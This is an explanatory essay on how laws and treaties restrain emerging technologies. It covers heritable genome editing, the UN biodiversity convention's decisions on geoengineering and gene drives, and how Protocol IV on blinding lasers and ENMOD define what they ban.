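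This restraint does not prove that punishment works, because Egli's 2020 findings gave scientists another reason to stop, one that would have deterred a careful doctor even in a country with no law. But before 2018 China prohibited the practice without setting a penalty, and He Jiankui broke the prohibition openly enough to register his trial. The case is therefore a stronger argument for criminal penalties than for another statement by scientists.

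He Jiankui has not accepted his peers' verdict. Stein (2025) reports that he has gone "from repentant to defiant" and promises to return to work on gene-edited babies. Others may privately share some of his views. In a column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, a Boston journalist describes scientists who favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to argue for it in public. Support for the norm may therefore be weaker than it appears.

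### National laws and South Africa's reversal

In 2020 researchers surveyed policies on heritable genome editing in 96 countries. Seventy countries prohibited it, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none clearly allowed it. Some of these policies were only guidelines, including the Chinese one that He Jiankui broke.

The American restriction is unusual because it has to be renewed every year. For about a decade, Congress's annual spending bills have included a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A trial cannot lawfully begin without FDA review, so the clause works as a ban. In 2019 a House committee dropped the clause from a draft bill but restored it within weeks.

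South Africa came closest to opening a legal route. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines for research on heritable editing that left open the possibility of clinical trials. Researchers would have needed a strong medical reason, approval from an ethics committee and the health minister, and a plan for long-term monitoring. After academic critics objected that the guidelines allowed for the birth of edited children, the council repealed them in July 2025.

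In *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) defend the guidelines and accuse the critics of misrepresenting them. They concede that the council had consulted little beyond research ethics committees, which left it with few allies when the criticism came. They argue that South Africa's health law forbids manipulating human genetic material only "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If they are right, the law does not ban heritable editing, although a trial would still need ethical approval. They also cite a 2022 public consultation in which nearly all participants supported edits that would protect children against tuberculosis and HIV, provided the method was safe. Participants firmly opposed edits to intelligence or appearance.

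### The embryo-editing companies

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had briefly been married to He, announced a company called Manhattan Project. It was the first to say publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). The company, by then renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 because its founders had fallen out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. By September Origin was testing its method on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

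Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States and obey federal and state rules. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026). Most of these laws are meant for seriously ill patients who want unapproved drugs, so they probably would not cover an embryo.

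Two other companies have considered working abroad. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans have possible exceptions. Bootstrap Bio has discussed gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. None of the companies is known to have started a pregnancy.

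Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, and its licences forbid companies to use them for heritable changes. A company that ignored this could face a lawsuit even in a country without a ban, provided the patents applied there.

The medical need is also small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would matter most to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen babies a year in the United States. In sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, there may be thousands of such couples, but few could afford the treatment at first.

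Some people in the field conclude that the real market is enhancement. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that heritable editing would be useful only for enhancement, and said that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Present methods are far from making this possible, because intelligence depends on very many genes, and Egli thinks about five may be the most that can be edited in a single embryo. But a company could sell editing to parents who hope for a smarter child long before the method works. Nucleus Genomics, which already sells embryo tests that predict IQ with low accuracy, is to support the next stage of Egli's research.

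This research is lawful, and it is gradually removing one of the main reasons for restraint. Columbia's scientists are looking for ways to avoid mosaicism, and a team led by the University of Cambridge has used base editing to study how embryos develop. If such work made editing reliable, the case for a ban would rest more on objections to changing future generations, and people disagree about those much more than about safety. In the United States, the ban would probably be tested first in Congress, where one spending bill without the usual clause would let the FDA consider a trial.

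## What force do the UN biodiversity decisions on geoengineering and gene drives have?

None of these decisions is legally binding. Since 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting nature, have asked governments to hold back sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation, geoengineering and gene drives. Campaigners call several of the decisions moratoria, but ignoring one does not in itself break a treaty. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific despite two of these decisions.

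The decisions have still had some influence. Germany delayed an ocean experiment in 2009 partly because of one of them, and Mexico cited another in 2023 when it said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild, but the technology is still in development, which explains this better than the decision on gene drives does.

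### What can the conference decide?

Governments adopted the convention in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the following month, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). It has 196 parties, including every member of the United Nations except the United States. President Clinton signed it in 1993, but the Senate has never voted on it. The conference often addresses requests to "other Governments", but the United States has no duties under the convention and no vote at its meetings.

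The conference of the parties can adopt binding protocols, such as the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms and requires risk assessments. But the convention gives the conference no general power to create new duties by an ordinary decision.

The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they take these decisions by consensus, and delegates often spend hours on a single verb.

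### Four decisions and their verbs

| Subject and year | Operative verb | What governments should hold back | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seeds, 2000 | "Recommends" | Approval of field tests and sales | Field tests once data justify them; sales once assessments show the seeds are safe and beneficial |
| Ocean fertilisation, 2008 | "Requests" parties and "urges" others | All such activities, until there is adequate science and a global control system | Small, non-commercial scientific studies in coastal waters |
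| Geoengineering, 2010 | "Invites" governments to consider guidance | Activities that may affect biodiversity, until there is adequate science and governments have considered the risks | Small scientific studies in a controlled setting |
| Gene drives, 2018 | "Calls upon" | Releases into the environment, including experimental ones | Releases that meet three conditions |

The 2000 decision concerned plants engineered to produce sterile seed, so farmers could not replant what they saved. An American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture had patented a method in 1998, which opponents named "Terminator". No company has sold such seeds, but the decision was probably not the main reason. Monsanto, which planned to buy the seed company, had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise them, and India and Brazil later banned them by law.

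The 2008 decision followed a plan by another American company, Planktos, to scatter iron near the Galápagos Islands. Adding iron to parts of the ocean where it is scarce makes microscopic algae grow. The algae absorb carbon dioxide, and if they sink deep enough when they die, the carbon may stay out of the atmosphere for centuries. Planktos hoped to sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide absorbed, but ran out of money in early 2008.

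Two years later the parties extended the approach to geoengineering in general. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the wording of their decision. A footnote counts any technology as geoengineering if it deliberately reduces sunlight, or increases the uptake of carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. It excludes equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air.

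The gene drive decision is the most permissive. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* quotes the text, under which governments should "only consider introducing" gene drive organisms once they have carried out a scientific risk assessment of the particular case and put measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, they must also have "sought or obtained" the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities. Because of the "or", a government could ask a community, receive a refusal and still argue that it had met the condition.

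### Are these decisions moratoria?

Campaigners argue that the word "until" makes the 2010 decision a moratorium. Under its main clause, governments would ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until" there is an adequate scientific basis for it. ETC Group (2024), a research and campaign organisation, adds that the parties reaffirmed the decision by consensus in 2024 and went further by urging members to ensure its implementation. Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, also calls the decision a moratorium, but notes that the smallest experiments generally fall outside it.

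Lawyers who reject the label point to the clause's opening words, in which the parties only "invite" governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance". A state that considers the guidance and then goes ahead has arguably done what the conference asked. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* accordingly describes the decisions as endorsing a precautionary approach and urging caution.

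Later decisions support this reading. In 2012 the parties noted that the world lacked effective controls on geoengineering and that there was "no common understanding" on where to place them. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, they recalled in 2016 that customary law and the precautionary approach would still form "an incomplete basis for global regulation". They also observed that very few parties had reported what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision. These statements suggest that the governments probably did not think they had imposed a worldwide ban.

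Campaign literature sometimes overstates how strict the decision is. A briefing on marine geoengineering by ETC Group (2024) lists a guarantee of no transboundary harm among the conditions for lifting the moratorium. The 2010 text has no such separate condition, and cites the convention's article on harm to other countries only when describing the research it allows.

The 2010 geoengineering decision is a weak moratorium, if a moratorium can be voluntary. The 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation is closer to a moratorium, because the parties directly requested each other to ensure that fertilisation did not take place. The gene drive decision is not a moratorium even by a loose definition, since any government can approve a release once it judges that the conditions are met.

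A non-binding decision can affect how courts read a binding treaty. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice held that recommendations adopted by consensus under a treaty may be relevant to interpreting it. The biodiversity convention requires its parties, as far as possible and appropriate, to assess projects likely to do serious harm to biodiversity. A court could use the 2010 decision to judge whether a government had assessed a geoengineering project properly, although no international court is known to have done so.

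### A binding rule for the sea

States have drafted a binding rule on ocean fertilisation under a different treaty, the 1996 London Protocol, which restricts the dumping of waste at sea. In October 2008 its members agreed, in a non-binding resolution, that they should allow fertilisation only for "legitimate scientific research". In October 2013 they adopted an amendment that would make this limit binding.

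Under the amendment, a party "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed type of marine geoengineering unless the list provides for a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only type listed so far. A government could permit it only after assessing the project as genuine research and making sure it would limit pollution as far as practicable. The members could add other techniques to the list.

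The protocol has more than fifty members, and two thirds of them must accept the amendment before it enters into force. By 2023 only six had done so: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. Most governments have no fertilisation project to regulate, so they have little reason to spend parliamentary time on it. Some may also hesitate because interest in using the ocean to remove carbon has grown since 2013. Even if the amendment enters into force, it would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

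### Iron in the Southern Ocean and the Pacific

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for an Indian-German experiment called LOHAFEX. The scientists planned to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean with iron and track the resulting algae for several weeks. Campaigners protested that this broke the 2008 decision, which exempted only studies in coastal waters. The objection especially embarrassed Germany, because it had hosted the conference that adopted the decision and still held the conference's presidency.

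The German environment ministry asked for the experiment to stop. The research ministry suspended it while the ship was at sea, ordered further assessments of the experiment's environmental and legal risks, and let the scientists proceed after about two weeks. The algae grew, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom and little carbon sank.

The 2008 decision gave the environment ministry a basis for objecting and led to extra scrutiny, but it did not stop the experiment, even though a natural reading of "coastal waters" would exclude the middle of the Southern Ocean. The German government could more easily defend the voyage under the London resolution, which had no such geographical limit.

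The next case was harder to defend as research. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread iron sulphate in international waters west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in western Canada. The village of Old Massett paid for the project, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Russ George, the former head of Planktos, helped run it. The public learned of it in October, during the biodiversity conference in India.

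The project was large, far from the coast and partly commercial, so it fell outside the exceptions in both the 2008 and 2010 decisions, but neither decision stopped it. Canada's environment department investigated, and searched the company's offices in 2013, but it relied on the Canadian law against dumping at sea, which implements the London agreements. No charges are known to have followed. The project also gave governments a reason to adopt the London amendment later in 2013.

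### Balloons and sunlight

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with particles in the stratosphere. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilogrammes of material, such as chalk dust, from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything.

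The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology was too dangerous to develop and that nobody had consulted the Saami. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted the public, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The 2010 decision probably did not cause this outcome. A flight that released no particles could not affect biodiversity through geoengineering, and the later release would probably have qualified for the exception for small studies. The decision may have added to general suspicion of such work, but local opposition and Harvard's own promise to take advice are enough to explain the outcome.

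The decision played a clearer part in Mexico. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched two balloons from Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. It planned to sell "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their emissions. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the biodiversity convention's moratorium and complained that the company had not sought consent.

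A few grams of sulphur dioxide could hardly harm biodiversity, so the decision probably did not cover the launches. Mexico could have prohibited them anyway, but the decision let the government present its ban as carrying out an international agreement. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, the one large country outside the convention. When a technology fits in a van, a company can easily avoid a ban by moving to a neighbouring country that allows it.

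Larger companies and public agencies have since entered the field. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and equipment for spreading them. It says it would deploy them only if governments asked it to. Also in 2025, the British government agency ARIA announced a research programme of about £57 million that includes small outdoor experiments. ETC Group's *Biodiversity* page describes the British funding as a "direct contravention of agreed international moratoria and norms". This overstates the conflict if the experiments are small enough to qualify for the exception, especially if the agency has assessed their effects in advance. The 2010 decision did not deter the company's investors or the agency.

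### Mosquitoes in Africa

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. A typical drive carries instructions for the CRISPR enzyme. In cells that become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all the mosquito's offspring then inherit the drive. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive which made females infertile had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

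Opponents had tried to stop field releases two years earlier, when the convention's parties met in Cancún. Some governments supported a moratorium, but the final agreement only urged caution, as Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reported. The 2018 conditions were a compromise between these governments and others, including African ones, that wanted to keep releases possible. Both sides welcomed the result. Jim Thomas of ETC Group told Down To Earth that the conditions would let local communities "step on the brakes on this exterminator technology".

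Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College, has worked in several African countries and ran its first field tests in Burkina Faso. It released sterile male mosquitoes there in 2019, and males engineered to produce mostly male offspring in August 2025. Neither type carried a gene drive. The team wanted to learn how modified mosquitoes survive and move, and to give regulators and villagers experience with releases before anyone proposed releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive.

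Within days of the second release, Burkina Faso's military government suspended the whole project and ordered the team to destroy its samples. Local campaigners had long opposed the project. The 2018 decision did not require the suspension, because it covers organisms with gene drives and the released ones had none.

The 2018 decision probably reinforced a plan that Target Malaria's researchers would have followed anyway. Their step-by-step approach fits the decision's conditions, but World Health Organization guidance from 2014 had also recommended testing modified mosquitoes in stages, and national biosafety laws already required approval. In 2024 the parties welcomed new voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms. Target Malaria praised that guidance's case-by-case approach, which is some evidence that it did not expect the convention to block its work.

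### Do the decisions block useful research?

Andrea Crisanti, one of the Imperial College scientists, told Scientific American in 2016 that a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology". He and others feared that it would scare off funders and prevent field tests. Even a non-binding moratorium could do this, since a foundation or university may avoid a project that the UN appears to have condemned. If the technology turned out to work against malaria, a delay of several years could lead to many deaths.

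A scientific group advising UNESCO's oceanographic commission also criticized the 2008 decision. It called the restriction to coastal waters arbitrary and counterproductive, because the most useful experiments had taken place in the open ocean, where algae lack iron. Researchers ran about a dozen such experiments between 1993 and 2009, but no comparable one for more than a decade after LOHAFEX. The controversy probably contributed to this gap, although disappointing results had also made the method less attractive.

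Defenders reply that the decisions do not restrict laboratory work or computer modelling, and that they allow small field studies. The parties also called for more research in 2016 and 2024 on how geoengineering would affect biodiversity and society, as the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering points out.

The reply is weaker for experiments that cannot stay small. A balloon test can show how particles behave in the air, but not how the monsoon would respond to years of dimmer sunlight. A gene drive may spread beyond the trial site, so even the first field trial could amount to a permanent release. Supporters of restraint see this as the best reason for caution, while researchers see it as a sign that the exceptions do not cover the experiments they will eventually need. Both are right about the technology. In practice, national governments and local opponents have stopped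 more experiments than the UN decisions have, though the gene drive decision at least lists what a government should check before approving a release.

### Recent votes, from Nairobi to Yerevan

In February 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, a separate body in which all UN members take part, to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. Several African, Pacific and Latin American governments wanted the resolution to oppose use of the technology, which the United States and Saudi Arabia, among others, resisted. Switzerland withdrew the proposal when it became clear no text would win consensus, so the assembly neither restricted the technology nor commissioned a study.

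The biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, reaffirmed its earlier geoengineering decisions that November. According to the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, the new text "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments" to implement them. "Urges" is stronger than "invites", but the decisions themselves were still guidance. The conference also adopted a decision on synthetic biology, the wider field that includes gene drives. Target Malaria called the outcome positive, but *COP16*, a report by Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) for the campaigning Third World Network, called it "disappointingly hollow" because it did not explicitly continue a process for monitoring new technologies.

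In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. It adopted a policy on synthetic biology instead, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the vote in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) but acknowledged that the policy was "not a blanket endorsement". The policy does not bind governments, but it weakens the claim that conservationists as a group want a ban.

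The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were still divided when they prepared for their October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The convention's August draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (2026), used square brackets to mark wording that delegates had not agreed on. They had not settled whether the conference would "remind" or "urge" parties to take a precautionary approach. They also had not settled whether to set up a new expert group, which might study the combination of artificial intelligence with synthetic biology, or to declare such a group unnecessary. Third World Network (2026) reported that delegates had run out of time to settle their major differences.

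The Yerevan conference ended on 31 October with agreement on all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's official announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology among the subjects of nearly 50 decisions. It mentions no new limit on geoengineering or gene drives, and no change to the 2010 and 2018 decisions. The parties will next meet in Ecuador in 2028.

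## How do you define a technology that barely exists?

The diplomats who wrote preemptive bans often had no finished product to describe, so they defined what was banned by a place, the purpose of a design, the size of an effect, a person's aim or a moral phrase. Each method leaves a gap, and governments often knew about it when they accepted the text.

The two best-documented cases are Protocol IV, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and ENMOD, the 1977 convention on environmental warfare. The records of both include wording that the negotiators considered and rejected.

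### Five ways to draw the line

| Method | Where drafters used it | What the text specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Antarctic Treaty, Outer Space Treaty, Seabed Treaty | An area, such as the seabed beyond 12 nautical miles | The same weapon anywhere else, and disputes at the edge, such as fractional orbits |
| Designed purpose | Protocol IV | Laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently | A laser built for another purpose that blinds just as well |
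| Scale of effect | ENMOD | Effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" | Smaller attacks of the same kind |
| Act or aim | Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Changing the genome with the "aim" of altering descendants | The same change as a side effect of another aim |
| Moral phrase | UN Declaration on Human Cloning | Cloning incompatible with "human dignity" | Whatever each government thinks dignity allows |

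Drafters need to know the least about a technology when they ban it from a particular place. For example, the Seabed Treaty's negotiators could ban nuclear missiles from the ocean floor without predicting what those missiles would look like.

The methods also differ in how early anyone can detect a breach. An inspector in Antarctica can find a forbidden weapon before it is used. A laser's designed purpose is also fixed before its first use, but the proof may be in secret design documents. The scale of an environmental attack becomes clear only afterwards, and a court has to infer a person's aim from their words and actions. Governments that agree on all the facts of cloning still disagree about what human dignity requires, so evidence cannot settle that question.

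None of these methods defines a weapon by its measurements, an approach that works best for weapons that already exist. The 400-gramme limit of 1868 separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, and the negotiators knew both well. In 1995 nobody proposed a comparable limit on a laser's power or wavelength. According to Doswald-Beck, the ICRC thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to write and would delay the protocol.

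### From banning blinding to banning a weapon

In August 1994, during the preparations for the Vienna conference, Sweden and the ICRC each proposed a text on lasers that would have banned an act. By October 1995 the main rule had become a ban on a type of weapon.

| Text | What it would forbid | What an accuser would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | Using laser beams against people to damage their eyesight seriously | That the user intended or expected the damage |
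| ICRC, August 1994 | Blinding as a method of warfare, and using laser weapons against eyesight | That an army blinded people as a method, or used lasers against their eyes |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using beams that blind permanently against people's eyesight, and using laser weapons "primarily designed" to blind | Either how an army used a beam or what a weapon was mainly for |
| Final Article 1, October 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons designed, even in part, to blind the naked eye permanently | What the designers meant the weapon to do |

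The ICRC's text was the broadest. Its first sentence, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", did not mention lasers, so it would have covered any later invention that blinds people. The ICRC also avoided Sweden's reference to what the user intended or expected. At an informal meeting, though, several governments said they could accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not a ban on blinding that named no weapon.

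The chairman's draft banned both blinding people with lasers and the weapons for doing so. It excused blinding that was incidental to a legitimate use of lasers. Most delegations were reasonably happy with it, but France and Britain feared that the ban on blinding did not sufficiently protect soldiers who blinded someone by accident.

At Vienna, negotiators weakened the ban on blinding people to a duty to take care. Germany tried to keep a ban by limiting it to orders to blind people. Some delegations replied that soldiers give orders too, so they could still face charges. China thought the German text too weak because it did not cover a soldier who blinded enemies on his own initiative. The United States would not accept the phrase "method of warfare", which had already caused it difficulty over the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

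On the evening of 3 October, Sweden called a few delegations together for informal talks that produced the present Article 2. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with any laser system. As Britain and the United States had wanted, the duty falls on the state, not the individual soldier.

### "Specifically designed" and "unenhanced vision"

The key words of Article 1, "specifically designed", came from the policy the Pentagon announced a month earlier. Delegates soon found they disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans said it included a weapon for which blinding was only one function. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred the chairman's word, "primarily".

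The ICRC objected that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate. It persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the article, which now covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

The addition mattered because few armies would have admitted to building a laser only for blinding. Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten laser weapons. The American military described their function as disrupting optical devices, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but all ten could apparently blind people too. If "specifically" had meant "exclusively", the ban might have covered none of them.

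The phrase "unenhanced vision" narrowed the article again. The American delegation wanted the phrase so that the ban would not cover lasers that attack optical systems. When others asked what it meant, the Americans proposed the explanation now in the text, which refers to the naked eye or the eye with "corrective eyesight devices", meaning glasses or contact lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision, so Article 1 does not protect him.

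The exemption for incidental blinding in Article 3 changed late in the talks. Until 3 October, delegations had been satisfied with the chairman's version, which did not mention optical equipment. They added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment", the protocol's best-known loophole, during the same evening talks that produced Article 2's general duty to take precautions. Some delegations apparently would not have accepted Article 2 otherwise.

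### Why 20/200?

The United States wanted a precise definition of permanent blindness, since a laser often destroys only part of a person's sight. Austria suggested the World Health Organization's standard for "blindness and low vision", which Doswald-Beck gives as visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normally sighted person can see from 200 feet. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury.

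The ICRC brought John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, to Vienna to advise the delegates. He told them that visual acuity was the wrong test. It measures blur, and the World Health Organization's definitions reflected its work on cataracts, which cloud the whole lens, whereas a laser burns away part of the retina. Marshall and Sir John Wilson, an expert on blindness representing the UN Development Programme, recommended describing the victim's loss of sight instead, as "permanent, seriously disabling and irreparable".

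A few delegations insisted on a numerical threshold for blindness, saying they needed one to establish whether someone had violated the protocol. One added that its weapons designers needed it too. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision and, because of this demand, equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, "measured using both eyes".

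The delegates knew that the scale was a poor measure of laser injuries, but it was the only internationally recognised one. It does not measure field of vision, so a person could lose much of their peripheral vision and still read the chart well. Someone blinded in one eye could also pass the test with the other. Marshall did offer one reason to accept the 20/200 threshold. Cataract patients with vision worse than that could not read or get around, and a laser injury was likely to leave people just as helpless.

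### A laser sold to destroy gunsights

Suppose a company sells a rifle-mounted laser and advertises it only as a way to destroy enemy gunsights. It would resemble the LCMS, an American weapon whose maker said its main objective was to "detect, jam and suppress" an enemy's optical and aiming equipment.

Under Article 1, the buyer may not use the laser if its designers also meant it to blind the naked eye permanently. Examining the beam isn't enough to establish their intent because, as Peters notes, the wavelength and energy needed to destroy a sensor are similar to those that damage an eye. A lawyer would also need the army's original requirements, the test reports and the training manual. The laser is probably illegal if the manual includes instructions to aim at the faces of enemy infantry, but an identical laser with a more careful manual may be lawful.

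If the gunsight uses a camera and a screen, Article 3 excuses the blinding of a bystander as incidental. If it is an ordinary telescopic sight, the beam passes through the glass into the gunner's eye, but Article 1 still does not apply because his vision is enhanced. Doswald-Beck argues that Article 3 cannot excuse such direct blinding. But the act needs an excuse only if another rule forbids it, and the most relevant remaining rule, Article 2, also protects only unenhanced vision. Her argument therefore relies more on the protocol's purpose than on its wording.

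Snipers are the hardest case for the company's account of its product. In *Blinded by the Light*, McCall (1997) pointed out that fighting snipers seemed to be the only clearly stated mission for such lasers, and that a laser used this way is a weapon against people. The protocol would nevertheless protect a sniper who aimed with the naked eye better than one who used a telescopic sight.

A soldier might also misuse a lawful laser by firing it at someone's unprotected eyes. This would not clearly breach Article 1, which depends on the weapon's design, but a state that ordered or tolerated the practice would breach its duty under Article 2. The same could apply to a rangefinder, but it is unclear whether using one to blind someone makes it a "laser weapon", because the protocol does not define "weapon". Only Austria proposed a definition, according to *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding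 Laser Weapons* (1998).

The ban on transfer covers only the weapons described in Article 1, so the company may export the laser if it falls outside that description. The company could also change the laser's stated purpose. In 1998 Human Rights Watch reported that the American military appeared to be modifying some of its earlier blinding lasers, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. Reliably lowering a laser's power makes it safer, but changing only its stated purpose would just make a violation harder to prove.

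Peters proposed asking whether a weapon's function is to target eyesight, whatever its makers say they designed it for. This test would cover lasers aimed at telescopic sights, but adopting it would have required the agreement of the United States, which had insisted on keeping such lasers outside the ban.

### How large is "widespread"?

ENMOD's drafters could not list the weapons they wanted to ban because most of them did not exist, so they set conditions instead. ICRC (2026) lists three: the use must be hostile, it must cause destruction, damage or injury to another party, and its effects must be widespread, long-lasting or severe.

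The negotiators also agreed on what these last words mean, in definitions that the United Nations reprints in its treaty series:

- **Widespread** means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting** means lasting for months, or about a season.
- **Severe** means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

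UNODA explains that the definitions are part of the negotiating record rather than the convention itself, so they guide interpretation but do not quite have the force of an article.

Suppose an air force seeds the clouds over an enemy valley of 600 square kilometres for three weeks. Extra rain falls across the whole valley, washes out the roads and destroys two bridges, and conditions return to normal within days of the last flight. The effects are widespread but not long-lasting, and lawyers could argue about whether the loss of two bridges is severe. Because the convention covers effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", the area affected is enough. The campaign breaks the convention if both countries are parties and the victim can show that the seeding caused the damage.

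If the valley covered only 60 square kilometres, the same three weeks of rain would not by itself meet the area or duration test. The attack would be illegal only if its effects were severe, for instance if a flood submerged a village, or if they lasted about a season. A ruined harvest might count as lasting that long, even though the flights stopped after three weeks.

The word "or" makes ENMOD much stricter than a rule adopted in the same year. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. An attack must meet all three conditions to be forbidden, and the negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades, so the three-week campaign over the larger valley would fall far short of the protocol's threshold.

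The treaty's text does not settle whether to count repeated attacks separately or together. Each seeding over Laos during the Vietnam War usually affected the weather for about half an hour. If lawyers judge every flight separately, such an operation may never reach the threshold, but if they add the flights together, several rainy seasons over a large area might. The drafting history favours judging them separately, because the Pentagon had wanted the threshold partly to keep rainmaking lawful.

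Lawyers also disagree about which methods count. ENMOD covers techniques that change the environment "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Cloud seeding clearly qualifies, but on the usual reading, bombing a mountainside to start a landslide does not. *A Sleeping Giant?* (Jarose, 2024) traces this reading largely to the negotiators' own examples, which included earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones. Lawyers later concluded that the convention covered only futuristic weapons, and since nobody built such weapons, many dismissed it as a "toothless tiger".

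Jarose argues that the convention also covers simpler methods, such as burning and poisoning, if their effects are large enough. The parties' 1992 decision that widespread herbicide use can violate the convention supports this view, but the view is harder to reconcile with the words "natural processes", since a fire bomb can destroy a forest without relying on the weather. The dispute also illustrates the risk that when drafters write about a technology that does not exist yet, readers may treat their guesses as limits.

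### Did Protocol IV freeze the science of 1995?

In January 2015, *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, a post on the American law and security website Just Security, attacked the ban on blinding lasers. The US Navy had just put a laser on the USS *Ponce* that could burn aircraft and small boats. The post argued that in war the Navy could lawfully kill an enemy sailor with such a laser, provided it did not set out to cause unnecessary suffering, but could not use a laser designed to blind him.

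The post accused the ICRC of treating blindness as worse than death and of ignoring medical progress. A follow-up, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, extended the criticism to other treaties, arguing that a ban on a named technology preserves a "snapshot in time" and may force armies to use something deadlier. Its examples included tear gas, which soldiers may not use to drive enemies out of a trench, although the law allowed American forces in 1991 to bury Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches using tanks fitted with ploughs. The follow-up proposed regulating the effects of weapons through general principles, such as proportionality and the rule against unnecessary suffering.

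Nothing in Protocol IV forbids a lethal laser, so the contradiction is real. But presenting blindness as an alternative to death is misleading if an army would blind its enemies and then kill them. McCall expected soldiers to follow a laser attack with conventional weapons, and thought a blinded pilot would probably crash. Peters cites Colonel Sam Gardiner, an American defence consultant, who described the same sequence for non-lethal weapons generally, with an army stopping the enemy and then going in "with conventional weapons" to "destroy them".

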